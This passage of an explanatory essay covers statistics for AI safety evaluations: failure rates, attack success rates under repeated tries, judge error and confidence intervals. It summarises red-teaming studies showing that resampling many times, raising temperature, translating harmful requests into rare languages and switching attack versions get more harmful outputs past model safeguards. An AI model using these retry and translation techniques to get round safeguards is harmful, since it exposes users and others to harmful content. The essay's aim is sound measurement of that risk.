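# One number or the whole distribution: choosing and checking summary statistics in AI safety evaluation

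## What an evaluation samples and what one number keeps

A safety evaluation tests how often, or how badly, an AI system does something its developers do not want. For language models, evaluators usually send the model a set of prompts, such as requests for help with fraud, and collect the outputs. A judge, which may be a person, a list of keywords, a trained classifier or another language model, then decides which outputs count as failures. The evaluators divide failures by attempts and publish the result, perhaps as a refusal rate, or as an attack success rate (ASR) if the prompts are attacks on the model's safeguards. This figure is a summary statistic, a single number computed from a distribution.

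If an evaluation has 1,000 prompts, the model answers each prompt once, and the judge marks 10 of the outputs as harmful, the evaluators report a failure rate of 1%. The arithmetic is correct, but chance affected the result at several points before they calculated it, and how informative the 1% is depends on which points those were.

### Where chance enters

A language model responds to a prompt by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picking a token at random according to those probabilities, and repeating. Each prompt therefore has a distribution of outputs, meaning all the texts the model might write and the probability of each. The prompt failure probability, written θ, is the total probability of the outputs that the judge would mark as failures. A prompt with θ = 0.01 produces a failure about once in a hundred tries.

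One output per prompt gives little information about a small θ. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 313 plainly harmful requests with no jailbreak (trick wording to get round the safeguards). They first took one output per request by greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely token. Depending on the model, between 0.3% and 16.6% of requests produced a harmful output. When they drew 10,000 random outputs per request, between 17.9% and 99.5% of requests produced a harmful output at least once. This means θ was small but not zero for many of these requests.

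*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) also treats the questions in a test as a random sample, drawn from a much larger population that nobody ever sees in full. A score like 1% can therefore describe either these 1,000 prompts or all prompts of the same sort. *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from NIST, the US standards agency, calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy, and notes that two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second.

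Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the chance in the outputs prediction noise and the chance in the choice of questions data noise. The two add up exactly. Variance measures how widely values scatter: it is the average squared distance from the mean, and the mean is the ordinary average. For pass-or-fail outputs the sum is

$$\text{total variance} = \operatorname{Var}(\theta) + \operatorname{E}[\theta(1-\theta)],$$

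where Var(θ) is the scatter of θ from prompt to prompt and the other term is the average scatter of outcomes within a prompt. Multiply it out and the right-hand side collapses to m(1 − m), where m is the mean of θ. With m = 0.01 that is 0.0099, whatever the split between the two terms. An evaluator who takes one output per prompt therefore cannot see the split at all. The split can differ a lot between tests with the same score: NIST describes two sets of reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. On one set the models were fairly consistent on each question and varied more between questions, and on the other it was the reverse.

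Rerunning the whole evaluation redraws every output, along with some things that evaluators rarely think of as random. Setting the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, to zero does less to prevent this variation than one would hope. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks in each of twelve configurations. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the runs at temperature zero varied about as much as the others. They point to floating-point rounding and the way servers batch requests. These tiny differences grow in an agent because each step builds on the earlier ones. Refusals also vary between runs. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful prompts to four smaller models and found that 5–12% of prompts changed label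 between five runs at temperature zero, though some of those changes came from the judge.

Setting the temperature to zero also changes the behavior that the evaluation measures. For example, when the answer is one token long, greedy decoding rounds each probability to 0 or 1, so a prompt with θ = 0.01 in normal use would have θ = 0 in the evaluation. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to get a steadier score.

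It is easy to underrate how much variation the judge adds to a score. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 repeatedly decide which of two models' answers to 500 prompts was better, keeping the prompts, answers and instructions fixed. The overall score moved by about one point between runs, although 21.2% of the individual verdicts changed. In the first pair of runs, 56 prompts moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so nearly all the movement cancelled in the average. Replacing the judge can change a score far more. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, scored attacks that translate a harmful request into a less common language, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. The success rate was 96.0% with a judge that looked only for refusal phrases, and 2.7% with a language model that checked whether the answer was specific and convincing.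 Many of the "successes" on one model were translations of the request back into English.

Some safety research instead samples the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Measures of a trained network's complexity often start from the posterior, a probability distribution over weights given the data and a prior (the assumptions made before seeing the data). Researchers can't list that distribution for a large network, so they use a sampler, a procedure that moves through nearby weights in small noisy steps, and average over the weights it visits. Each draw is a complete set of weights, and it is an open question whether the draws come from the intended posterior. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out that the standard guarantees for such samplers rest on assumptions that probably fail for neural networks.

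### The estimate and the thing estimated

The 1% is an estimate of a true quantity, called the estimand, which evaluators often leave unstated. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference with a clinical trial. If 65% of the patients on a new drug survive three years, that figure describes those patients. The doctor wants to know the survival rate among future patients, and the 65% is evidence about it. Likewise, an ASR is evidence about the success rate for attacks and requests outside the test.

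Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, use a format from drug-trial guidelines to define an estimand by its metric, its population, how the data are acquired, and how they are aggregated. In the running example, the metric is the judge's yes or no, and the population might be all the harmful requests that users would send. The data are one output per prompt at a stated temperature, and the aggregation is a plain mean. The estimand is then the average failure rate, the mean of θ over those requests. If the aggregation is instead "at least one failure in 50 tries", the same model has a different, usually much higher, true value.

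An estimate can differ from its estimand because of variance or bias. Variance is how much the estimate would change if the evaluation were repeated with fresh prompts and outputs. The 1% might become 0.8% or 1.3%, which is why a careful report includes error bars. Bias is the gap between the estimand and the average of the estimates over many repetitions. More samples reduce variance but not bias. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail exactly half the time and the judge is right on 80% of outputs from each. Because the judge errs in different directions on the two systems, their expected scores are 46% and 60%, and adding prompts would make this false difference look more certain without removing it.

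### What a reader cannot get back from the 1%

Two models can both score 1% on the 1,000 prompts but fail in different ways. The first fails on ten prompts every time and never on the other 990. The second fails on each prompt one time in a hundred. These are extreme cases, and real models fall between them.

| | Ten prompts always fail | Every prompt fails 1 time in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of θ | 0.01 | 0.01 |
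| 95th percentile of θ | 0 | 0.01 |
| Largest θ | 1 | 0.01 |
| Original ten failures that recur on a rerun | all ten | usually none |
| Prompts with at least one failure in 90 tries | 10 | about 595 |

A quantile is the value below which a stated share of a distribution lies. For the 95th percentile, that share is 95%. The tail is the rare, extreme part of the distribution beyond some high quantile, and in the left-hand column all the risk is in the tail. The last row uses the formula for the chance of at least one failure in K independent attempts, 1 − (1 − θ)^K. Nguyen and colleagues use the same numbers, with a 1% chance per attempt becoming about 60% over 90 attempts.

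Real models fall at varying points between the columns. Angell and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B had the same greedy failure rate, 1.6% of requests, but after 10,000 outputs per request the figures were 74.0% and 63.9%. Results varied much less between runs in *cua-speedrun* (2026), which ran GPT-6 Astra five times on each of 50 computer-use tasks. The model succeeded every time on 42 tasks, never on six, and four times out of five on the remaining two. The study measured successes rather than safety failures, but the arithmetic is the same. With probabilities so close to 0 or 1, a single run is nearly enough to characterize each task, though the average alone would not show that the probabilities were this extreme. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10–34% of the variance in outputs to repeated sampling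 from the same model, on creative work where one would expect such variation to be large.

The 1% figure also doesn't show which prompts failed. It is the same whether the ten failures are all requests for song lyrics or all requests for weapons, so the list of failing prompts is worth publishing, and doing so is easy. When Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword, 89.3% of the 112 about copyright got unstable decisions, and the share of full compliance was 45.9%. None of the 15 prompts about self-harm was unstable. With only one output per prompt, though, if the model resembles the right-hand column, the list shows only which prompts happened to fail in that run.

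A yes-or-no score also hides differences in severity, since a vague hint and a working set of instructions count the same if both fall on the same side of the line. The judge that Angell and colleagues used gives one of five scores from 0 to 1, and they counted 0.75 and above as harmful, so an output that scored 0.5 counted the same as a refusal. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) describes a defence for tool-using agents that brought the yes-or-no rate down to zero, yet one episode, 2% of the total, still reached level 4 on a severity scale where level 0 means that the agent took no consequential action. A single rate can also overstate serious harm. *MPIB* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on medical chatbots, counts both moderate-or-worse outcomes and high-severity harm. The two rates are close when the attacker writes openly in the user's message, but under indirect attacks they differ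 for many models, and the moderate-or-worse rate overstates the serious harm.

### Right number, wrong samples; right number, wrong decision

A single figure can be correct even when the samples misrepresent the distribution they came from. It can also be correct and still mislead the people using it to make a decision. Either problem can occur without the other.

Suppose a chatbot receives 100,000 harmful requests a day, half in English and half in Spanish, and every request in either language has θ = 0.01. One evaluator samples from the real mix. Another samples only English requests, which don't represent the traffic. Both should get about 1%, which is correct. A manager uses this figure to staff a team that reviews harmful outputs, where each request produces one output. A product designer uses it to decide whether users may press "regenerate" as often as they like, and assumes that a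 determined user will get a harmful answer to about 1% of requests.

| | Manager: how many harmful outputs per day? | Designer: what happens with unlimited retries? |
|---|---|---|
| Sample from the real mix | Right number, good decision (expect 1,000) | Right number, bad decision (about 60% of requests fail within 90 tries) |
| English requests only | Right number, good decision | Right number, bad decision |

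The sample changes only between rows and the decision only between columns, so all four combinations occur.

The English-only evaluator got the right rate because the two languages happened to fail equally often. If the Spanish requests had failed 3% of the time, the true rate would have been 2%, but the English sample would still have given 1%. An accurate average from an unrepresentative sample is worth relying on only if there is some reason to think the sample's error does not affect the average, or if there is some independent check. Hitchcock and Hoogland provide such a check for weight samplers. No theorem establishes that these samplers reproduce the posterior, but they give usable estimates of the local learning coefficient (a measure of a network's complexity) on networks where theory gives the true value.

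Testing 100,000 prompts instead of 1,000 would make the 1% estimate more precise, but the designer would be just as wrong about the button, because the mistake doesn't come from sampling.

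## Choosing the quantity from the decision it must inform

The 1% was accurate for both the manager and the designer, but only the manager could use it, because the designer's users could try again. An evaluator can catch this mistake before running anything by first naming the decision, then writing down how much harm a bad result would do (the loss) or the level at which the decision changes (the threshold). The statistic to estimate is the one that the loss or threshold depends on.

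Forecasting has a well-developed theory of that last step. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shows that the penalty for error determines which single number is the best forecast. It is the mean if the penalty is the squared error, the median if it is the absolute error, and some other quantile if each unit of overshoot is penalized more or less than each unit of undershoot. Gneiting also simulates a mismatch between forecast and penalty, in which three forecasters predict a volatile asset price 100,000 times. One knows the process behind the prices and always forecasts the true mean, another always forecasts 5, and the last always forecasts 0.05. The informed forecaster has by far the lowest squared error. On absolute error, the one who always forecasts 0.05 does slightly better than the informed forecaster, 0.96 to 0.97, and if the score divides each error by the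 forecast, the one who always forecasts 5 does best. The informed forecaster loses on these two scores only because the mean is not the best forecast under either of them.

### From a loss to a statistic

If every harmful output costs the same to clean up, the manager's expected bill for a day is the number of requests times the cost of one failure times the mean of θ. This is true even if failures come in clusters, because expected values add up whether or not the failures are independent. When some harms are worse than others, the manager needs the mean of a weighted quantity. *Expected Harm* (Chen, Tam and colleagues, 2026) defines the expected harm of a response as its severity multiplied by the probability that the user carries it out. This product has to be calculated for each response before averaging. If half the failures have severity 5 and a 1% chance of being carried out, and the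 other half have severity 1 and a 50% chance, the average expected harm is 0.275. Multiplying the average severity by the average chance gives 0.765.

Staffing the review team is a slightly different decision, because the manager has to pick a capacity. Suppose leaving a harmful output unreviewed is 19 times as bad as leaving a review slot idle. Adding slots is then worthwhile until the chance that the team needs the next one falls to 1 in 20, so the best capacity is the 95th percentile of the daily count of harmful outputs. With 100,000 independent requests a day and a 1% failure rate, that is about 1,052, barely above the mean of 1,000. If the rate is instead 0.5% on half of all days and 1.5% on the other half, perhaps because jailbreaks circulate for a while and then stop working, the average is still 1% but the 95th percentile rises to about 1,550.

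Some decisions depend on the chance of even one failure. A company might accept an agent that can delete customer databases only if the chance of any deletion in a year is below 5%. The statistic is then the probability of at least one failure in the year's n tasks. If the tasks are independent, this is 1 − (1 − m)^n, where m is again the mean of θ. With 100,000 tasks, m must be below about 1 in 2 million to meet the limit. The company still needs to estimate the mean, but 1,000 prompts are far too few to measure one that small.

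The designer has to consider a user who sends the same request repeatedly. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines ASR@N for this case as the expected share of harmful requests for which at least one of N independent attempts succeeds. The usual attack success rate is ASR@1. The right N depends on the product, for example on how many retries it allows.

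A rule that at most 5% of outputs may score above 3 for severity limits the 95th percentile of severity, while a limit on the average severity of the worst 5% needs a tail average. The overall mean can't replace either. *SHARP* (2026), a framework for measuring social harms from language models, criticises average bias scores because they reduce varied behaviour to one number and hide how the harm is distributed.

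### Two models with the same 1%

Of the two extreme models discussed earlier, model A fails on each prompt with probability 1%, and model B always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the rest.

Send each model n fresh prompts, drawn independently, and take one output per prompt. With model A, each output has a 1% chance of being a failure. With model B, each prompt has a 1% chance of being one of the bad ones. Either way the results are n independent events with probability 1%, and the chance of at least one failure is

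$$1-(1-0.01)^n,$$

which is 63.4% for n = 100. Nothing in these results can tell the models apart, and a decision that depends only on results of this kind doesn't need to. The mean suffices.

Now keep each prompt and retry it. Averaging the chance of at least one failure in k tries over all prompts gives

$$\text{ASR@}k = 1-\operatorname{E}\left[(1-\theta)^k\right].$$

After 100 tries, model A has failed on 63.4% of prompts and model B on 1%. Model B's retries only repeat the first result.

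With two tries the formula is 2m − m² − Var(θ), so variation in θ between prompts lowers ASR@2, which is 1.99% for model A and 1% for model B. With more tries, the formula also includes higher powers of θ. The mean alone only shows that ASR@k is between m (model B) and 1 − (1 − m)^k (model A). A published one-try rate of 1% is therefore compatible with any ASR@100 between 1% and 63.4%. Narrowing that range requires repeated outputs on the same prompts and, for large N, usually a fitted curve.

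| Decision | Statistic | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much clean-up to budget for 100,000 requests, one output each | 100,000 × m | 1,000 failures | 1,000 failures |
| Whether to accept the risk of any failure in 100 fresh requests | 1 − (1 − m)^100 | 63.4% | 63.4% |
| Whether to allow 100 tries at each request | ASR@100 | 63.4% | 1% |
| Whether to block prompts that fail more than one time in ten | Share of prompts with θ > 0.1 | 0% | 1% |

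The decision in the last row is about individual prompts. A blocklist would fix model B completely if someone could find the bad prompts, but it would not help model A.

In general, the mean of θ is enough when the decision concerns fresh prompts with one output each. If the decision concerns several outputs per prompt, or individual prompts, the evaluator also needs to know how θ varies between prompts.

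The rule assumes that the prompts in use come from the same population as the prompts in the test. If real users send a riskier mix, m changes, and so does every row of the table. The rule also assumes that prompts are newly drawn each time. Suppose a company draws 100 prompts once and reruns the same list every night. With model A, it sees a failure on 63.4% of nights. With model B, it sees one every night or never, depending on whether the list contains a bad prompt. NIST's distinction between benchmark and generalized accuracy comes from *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which calculates the two differently for this reason.

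The retry formula also assumes that tries at the same prompt are independent once θ is fixed. This is reasonable for a "regenerate" button that starts from the same text each time, but less reasonable if the user argues with the model in one long conversation, where each reply depends on the earlier refusals.

Persistent users also reword their requests. If every rewording counted as a fresh draw, 100 rewordings would succeed at least once with probability 63.4% against either model, so model B would be no safer than model A. Real rewordings seem to fall somewhere between fresh draws and repeats of the same request. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran nine versions of one automated attack on the model Mistral-7B, using 100 harmful requests. An attacker who picks a version blindly can expect to succeed on 39.7% of requests, the average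 across versions. One who knows the best version gets 69%, and one with time to try all nine gets 88%. The three strongest versions had rates of 53%, 55% and 69%. If they had succeeded independently, together they would have covered about 93% of the requests. They covered 88%, so changing the version did expose new requests, though some requests were hard for all three.

### What an attack success rate estimates

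These distinctions matter most when someone compares two published rates. Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a probability that a threat model defines. The threat model specifies success criteria (the verdicts an ideal judge would give), a distribution of goals (the harmful requests an attacker might want answered), and conditions such as the attacker's resources and access to the model. The evaluator must then choose an aggregation rule, which turns the results of individual attempts into success or failure on a goal. Changing any of these changes the estimand, even if the model stays the same. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, likewise argues that a harm rate depends on the elicitation procedure, scoring rule, threat model and sampling protocol as well as on the model.

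Chouldechova and colleagues then give two conditions that are together sufficient for a meaningful comparison. Conceptual coherence requires that the difference between the true values of the two estimands, if known exactly, would support the claim about safety or attack strength. Measurement validity requires that each published rate accurately measure its estimand.

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of incoherence is an earlier paper's comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, which scored 0.89 and 0.31. The higher-scoring attack drew eight outputs per request under each of 49 decoding settings (temperature and related controls), 392 in total, and kept the one that a scoring model rated highest. The other attack drew one output per request. A request with θ of only 0.01 will produce at least one success in 392 tries 98% of the time, so much of the gap could come from the number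 of tries. The researchers liken this to a drug trial that reports two-year survival for one group and three-year survival for the other.

They then separated the effect of the settings from the effect of the retries. They drew 49 outputs for each of the same 100 harmful prompts under each of the 49 settings, and added temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0, which were higher than the original study had used. On the 13B model, the average one-try success rate stayed at roughly 0.2 across the settings, except at the highest temperatures. The share of prompts with at least one success in 49 tries rose clearly with temperature.

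The explanation is in the per-prompt probabilities. As the temperature rose, θ fell for many prompts, while for others it moved from practically zero to a little above it. These changes roughly cancelled in the average but not under retries, because 1 − (1 − θ)^49 is very steep near zero. A prompt whose θ goes from 0 to 0.05 goes from no chance of a success in 49 tries to a 92% chance, while a prompt whose θ drops from 0.9 to 0.8 is still almost certain to succeed. Raising the temperature therefore made the model less like model B and more like model A. An evaluator who tracked only the average would have concluded that temperature hardly mattered.

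The average did not stay flat for every model. On the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, the one-try rate rose more noticeably with temperature, so both the mean and the spread changed.

The same researchers also tested whether elaborate jailbreaks beat plain repetition. They took 160 prompts from another study and, without any jailbreak, sampled 50 outputs per prompt from the 7B chat model at temperature 2.0. The success rate was 0.83. In the other study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 0.88 on the same model, also with about 50 tries, and most of the others scored below 0.6. The two studies used different judges, so their rates are not strictly comparable, but anyone who publishes a many-try success rate for a new attack should at least show that it beats repeating the plain prompt 50 times.

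Measurement validity can fail because of the prompts or because of the judge. Those 160 prompts were meant to break the usage policies of AI companies. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten "political activities" prompts against OpenAI's policy and judged that answering one would clearly violate it, answering seven was borderline, and answering two was clearly allowed, so a high success rate in that category is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

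For the judge they give a formula. If α is the true success probability, the expected one-try rate is

$$\operatorname{E}(\text{ASR}) = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of real failures that the judge catches and FPR is the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. When failures are rare, the second term can dominate. With α = 1%, a judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs gives an expected rate of 1.9%, and more than half of that is false alarms.

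Retries make this worse, because one false alarm is enough to count a request as a success. If a model never fails but a judge wrongly flags 1% of its outputs independently, the reported ASR@100 would be 63.4%, the same as for model A. Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar effect when they sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, 100 times each with no jailbreak. The success rate was 100% by refusal keywords and 50% by a language-model judge, while an informal manual check put it at about 42%. Many of the requests did seem to get through eventually, but anyone who chooses ASR@N needs a much more accurate judge than the one-try average requires, and should validate that judge on the whole best-of-N procedure.

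### The case for one comparable number

A single number still has advantages. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) calls ranking models on one quality score "easy and actionable", but adds that knowing when and why models fail is often much more important. People who approve a launch can't easily act on a histogram, and a team that commits to its number in advance can't later pick whichever statistic looks best. *From More to Better* (2026), on evaluating AI products, also notes that each new evaluation makes the results harder to interpret as a whole.

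Rankings of attacks are the least reliable. Feng and colleagues found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini had a lower ASR@1 than another but had overtaken it by 15 attempts. In another experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, an attack led a rival by 32 percentage points on one model, then trailed it by 50 after they changed the number and arrangement of attempts. Because they changed both, the whole swing can't be attributed to the number of attempts. Published rates also differ for reasons unrelated to the attack. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran one attack on one model with several reasonable implementations, all with a system prompt, and got rates from 71% to 85%. They also criticize the field for conflating single-attempt and many-attempt rates.

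If each model's prompts are sorted by θ and one model is lower at every percentile, that model also has the lower mean, the lower ASR@N for every N and the lower quantiles, so the choice of statistic doesn't affect which model looks safer. The curves for models A and B cross, because model B is lower on 99% of prompts and far higher on the last 1%. When curves cross, the models can't be ranked without specifying the decision the ranking must inform.

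A score that merges different kinds of error is even riskier, because it contains choices that readers can't see. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) notes that combining wrongful refusals and wrongful compliance into one number fixes a weight for each error and assumes a base rate of unsafe requests. Suppose a permissive model answers 10% of unsafe requests and never refuses a safe one, while a cautious model refuses 10% of safe requests and never answers an unsafe one. On a test where 90% of the requests are safe, the permissive model has a 1% error rate and the cautious one 9%. If 90% are unsafe, the permissive model has a 9% error rate and the cautious one 1%.

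The argument from thresholds is the strongest of the three if each threshold is tied to one decision. *EnterpriseVal* (2026), a proposed framework for companies, has the business owner, the model owner and the risk team agree on two thresholds per metric before anyone sees the results. The lower threshold is the minimum for any use and is based on how much harm a failure would do. The company may expand use without extra controls only if the worse end of the confidence interval clears the higher threshold on every metric, so a good average on one metric cannot make up for a bad result on another. *From More to Better* similarly allows that rare but damaging failures might block a launch even when average quality improves.

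Kaur bases the threshold on how bad a missed failure would be relative to a needless delay. If releasing a dangerous model would be 99 times as bad as holding back an acceptable one, the developer should release only when the probability that the model is dangerous, given the test results, is below 1%. The developer can't get that probability from an attack success rate alone, because it also depends on how often the same test would succeed against an acceptable model. If a red-team campaign would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% against an acceptable one, one failed campaign cuts the odds of danger by a factor of nine. If it would succeed 90% of the time against both, a failed campaign leaves the odds unchanged.

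Nguyen and colleagues prefer a curve of success against the number of tries to a single indicator. A team can publish the curve and still commit in advance to one point on it. If the product allows 50 tries per request, that point should be ASR@50. An evaluator who has drawn 50 outputs per prompt can calculate ASR@N for every smaller N from the same data, and a reader whose product allows only five tries can then look up ASR@5 on the curve.

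## Estimating an average failure rate and its error

When a decision depends on the average failure rate m, the evaluator should draw prompts at random from the population that matters and sample outputs at the settings users will get. The estimate of m is found by averaging the labels for each prompt, then averaging those results over all prompts. If one kind of prompt is over-represented, such as fraud requests that were easy to collect, the evaluator should weight each kind by its share of real traffic. The estimate's error is harder to determine, and depends on how many independent prompts the test contains and how often the judge is wrong.

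### Error bars for 10 failures in 1,000

With one output per prompt, each pass-or-fail score has variance m(1 − m), as before. The variances of independent scores add, so the total over n prompts has variance nm(1 − m). Dividing the total by n to get the average divides the variance by n². The square root of the result is the standard error:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n}}.$$

The evaluator doesn't know m and substitutes the observed 1%, which gives a standard error of 0.31 percentage points. By the central limit theorem, the average of a large sample roughly follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, which has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard errors of its mean. The 95% interval is therefore 0.38% to 1.62%.

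The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the exact binomial distribution of the failure count instead of the normal approximation. For 10 failures in 1,000, the lower end is 0.48%, the value of m at which 10 or more failures would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is 1.83%, the value at which 10 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. The interval therefore extends further above the 1% estimate than below it.

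When the normal interval misses the true failure rate, it is usually too low, which makes the model look safer than it is. If the true rate is 1% and the evaluator repeats the 1,000-prompt test many times, about 6.6% of the intervals lie entirely below the true rate, instead of the intended 2.5%. These intervals come from runs with five or fewer failures, because a low count lowers the estimate and also shrinks the standard error.

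In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against using the normal approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions, with true success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. At 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained it 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which resample the evaluator's data, also fell short of 95%. Bowyer et al. recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which corrects the normal approximation.

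Rare failures are harder to handle than the cases in these simulations, because the interval's accuracy depends on the number of failures as well as the number of prompts. With 100 prompts and a true rate of 1%, the normal interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time. In most of the other runs, the evaluator sees no failures and gets an interval of zero width.

| 95% interval | 10 failures in 1,000 | 0 failures in 1,000 |
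|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.38% to 1.62% | 0% to 0% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.48% to 1.83% | 0% to 0.37% |
| Wilson | 0.54% to 1.83% | 0% to 0.38% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.55% to 1.83% | 0.003% to 0.37% |

Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval to Clopper–Pearson because Clopper–Pearson is usually wider than necessary. But when the claim is that a failure rate is below some limit, Clopper–Pearson is worth keeping because a slightly wide interval is more cautious.

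### No failures at all

If a test finds no failures, the evaluator can still give an upper bound. The probability of n clean outputs in a row is (1 − m)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for m gives

$$m = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A thousand clean outputs therefore rule out failure rates above about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. (The table has 0.37% because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% on each side.) Kaur applies the exact version to the sizes of public safety benchmarks. A clean result on 520 prompts gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate, and one on 2,100 prompts, the largest suite in that review, gives 0.14%. If the true rate were 0.1%, a 313-prompt benchmark would show no failures 73% of the time.

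Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million takes about three million outputs without a failure. For ordinary software with a limit of one in a billion, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives a corresponding figure of three billion runs. A programmer can sometimes avoid running these tests by proving the program correct on all inputs except a set whose total probability is below the limit.

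A model whose true failure rate is half the limit would still probably fail the three-million-output test, because it would produce 1.5 failures on average and has a 78% chance of producing at least one. After one failure, the evaluator needs about 4.7 million outputs in total to support the same claim.

Comparing two rare failure rates also takes many runs. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a base model and a version fine-tuned on secure samples. Two thousand runs of each typically produced no failures, so it was impossible to tell whether the fine-tuning had helped. Measuring both rates directly took a few hundred thousand runs in total. Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs needed by drawing from a distribution in which failures are common and reweighting the results.

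### New prompts or more outputs per prompt

With n prompts and K outputs for each, the variance of the estimated average is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(\theta)+\frac{\operatorname{E}[\theta(1-\theta)]}{K}\right).$$

The two parts are Wang's data noise and prediction noise, which *Beyond the Singular* (2025) calls between-prompt and within-prompt variance. Adding outputs per prompt reduces only the within-prompt part, while adding prompts reduces both. For a fixed total of T = nK outputs, the expression becomes (K Var(θ) + E[θ(1 − θ)])/T. This is smallest at K = 1, so one output per prompt is best if new prompts are freely available, as *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) also concludes.

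How much this matters depends on the model. Of the two models from before, A fails 1% of the time on every prompt, and B fails every time on 1% of prompts. A third model, C, fails 20% of the time on 5% of prompts and never on the rest. Its average failure rate is also 1%, with a between-prompt variance of 0.0019 and a within-prompt variance of 0.0080. The table gives the standard error in percentage points.

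| Test | Model A | Model C | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, 1 output each | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 100 prompts, 10 outputs each | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 prompts, 1 output each | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 prompts, 10 outputs each | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.31 |

For model B, nine of every ten outputs in the last row are wasted.

New prompts are rarely free, however, since someone has to write and check them. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, give the best number of outputs per prompt when a prompt costs c_p and an output costs c_g:

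$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{E}[\theta(1-\theta)]}{\operatorname{Var}(\theta)}\cdot\frac{c_p}{c_g}}.$$

Suppose a prompt costs as much as 100 outputs, and the total budget equals the cost of 10,000 outputs. For model C, K* is about 20. With 20 outputs per prompt, the evaluator can afford 83 prompts, and the standard error is 0.53 points. With one output per prompt, the same budget covers 99 prompts, but the standard error is 1.0 points.

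Zhou and colleagues also measured the split, running 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On about 80% of problems, a model either passed all five times or failed all five times. For the median model, even unlimited repeats would narrow the confidence interval by only 14%. The same calculation for model C gives 56%. The 14% figure comes from code generated at a low temperature, 0.3, and may not carry over to refusals, where Angell and colleagues found many prompts with a small but nonzero θ. A pilot with two or three outputs per prompt is enough to estimate the split roughly.

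Repeats are more useful for two other purposes. The first is a claim about a fixed list of prompts, such as a regression test that a company reruns on every new version of its model. The claim doesn't extend to other prompts, so the between-prompt part of the variance drops out, leaving E[θ(1 − θ)]/(nK). Pooling all nK outputs as if they were independent gives the wrong interval for claims about new prompts and for claims about the fixed list. In the programming study, the pooled interval was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed list.

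The second is a comparison of two models on the same prompts. Prompts that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so much of the between-prompt variation cancels in the difference between their scores. Wang found that most of the remaining noise usually comes from the outputs, and averaging over repeated runs removes it. On a 164-question coding test, two models had to differ by 11 points to be statistically distinguishable when the evaluator treated their scores as unrelated. Pairing the scores by question and averaging over repeated runs lowered this to between 2 and 4 points.

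Some variation doesn't shrink when evaluators add prompts or repeats. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) puts variation from temperature and scoring method in this category. Running more prompts at one temperature doesn't show what the failure rate would be at another, so evaluators should report the result at a second setting next to the error bar.

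### Prompts that come in groups

The formulas so far treat every prompt as an independent draw. Many safety tests break this assumption, for example by putting each of 100 harmful requests into ten jailbreak templates. If the model refuses a request in one template, it will probably refuse the same request in others, so the 1,000 prompts contain less information than 1,000 unrelated ones.

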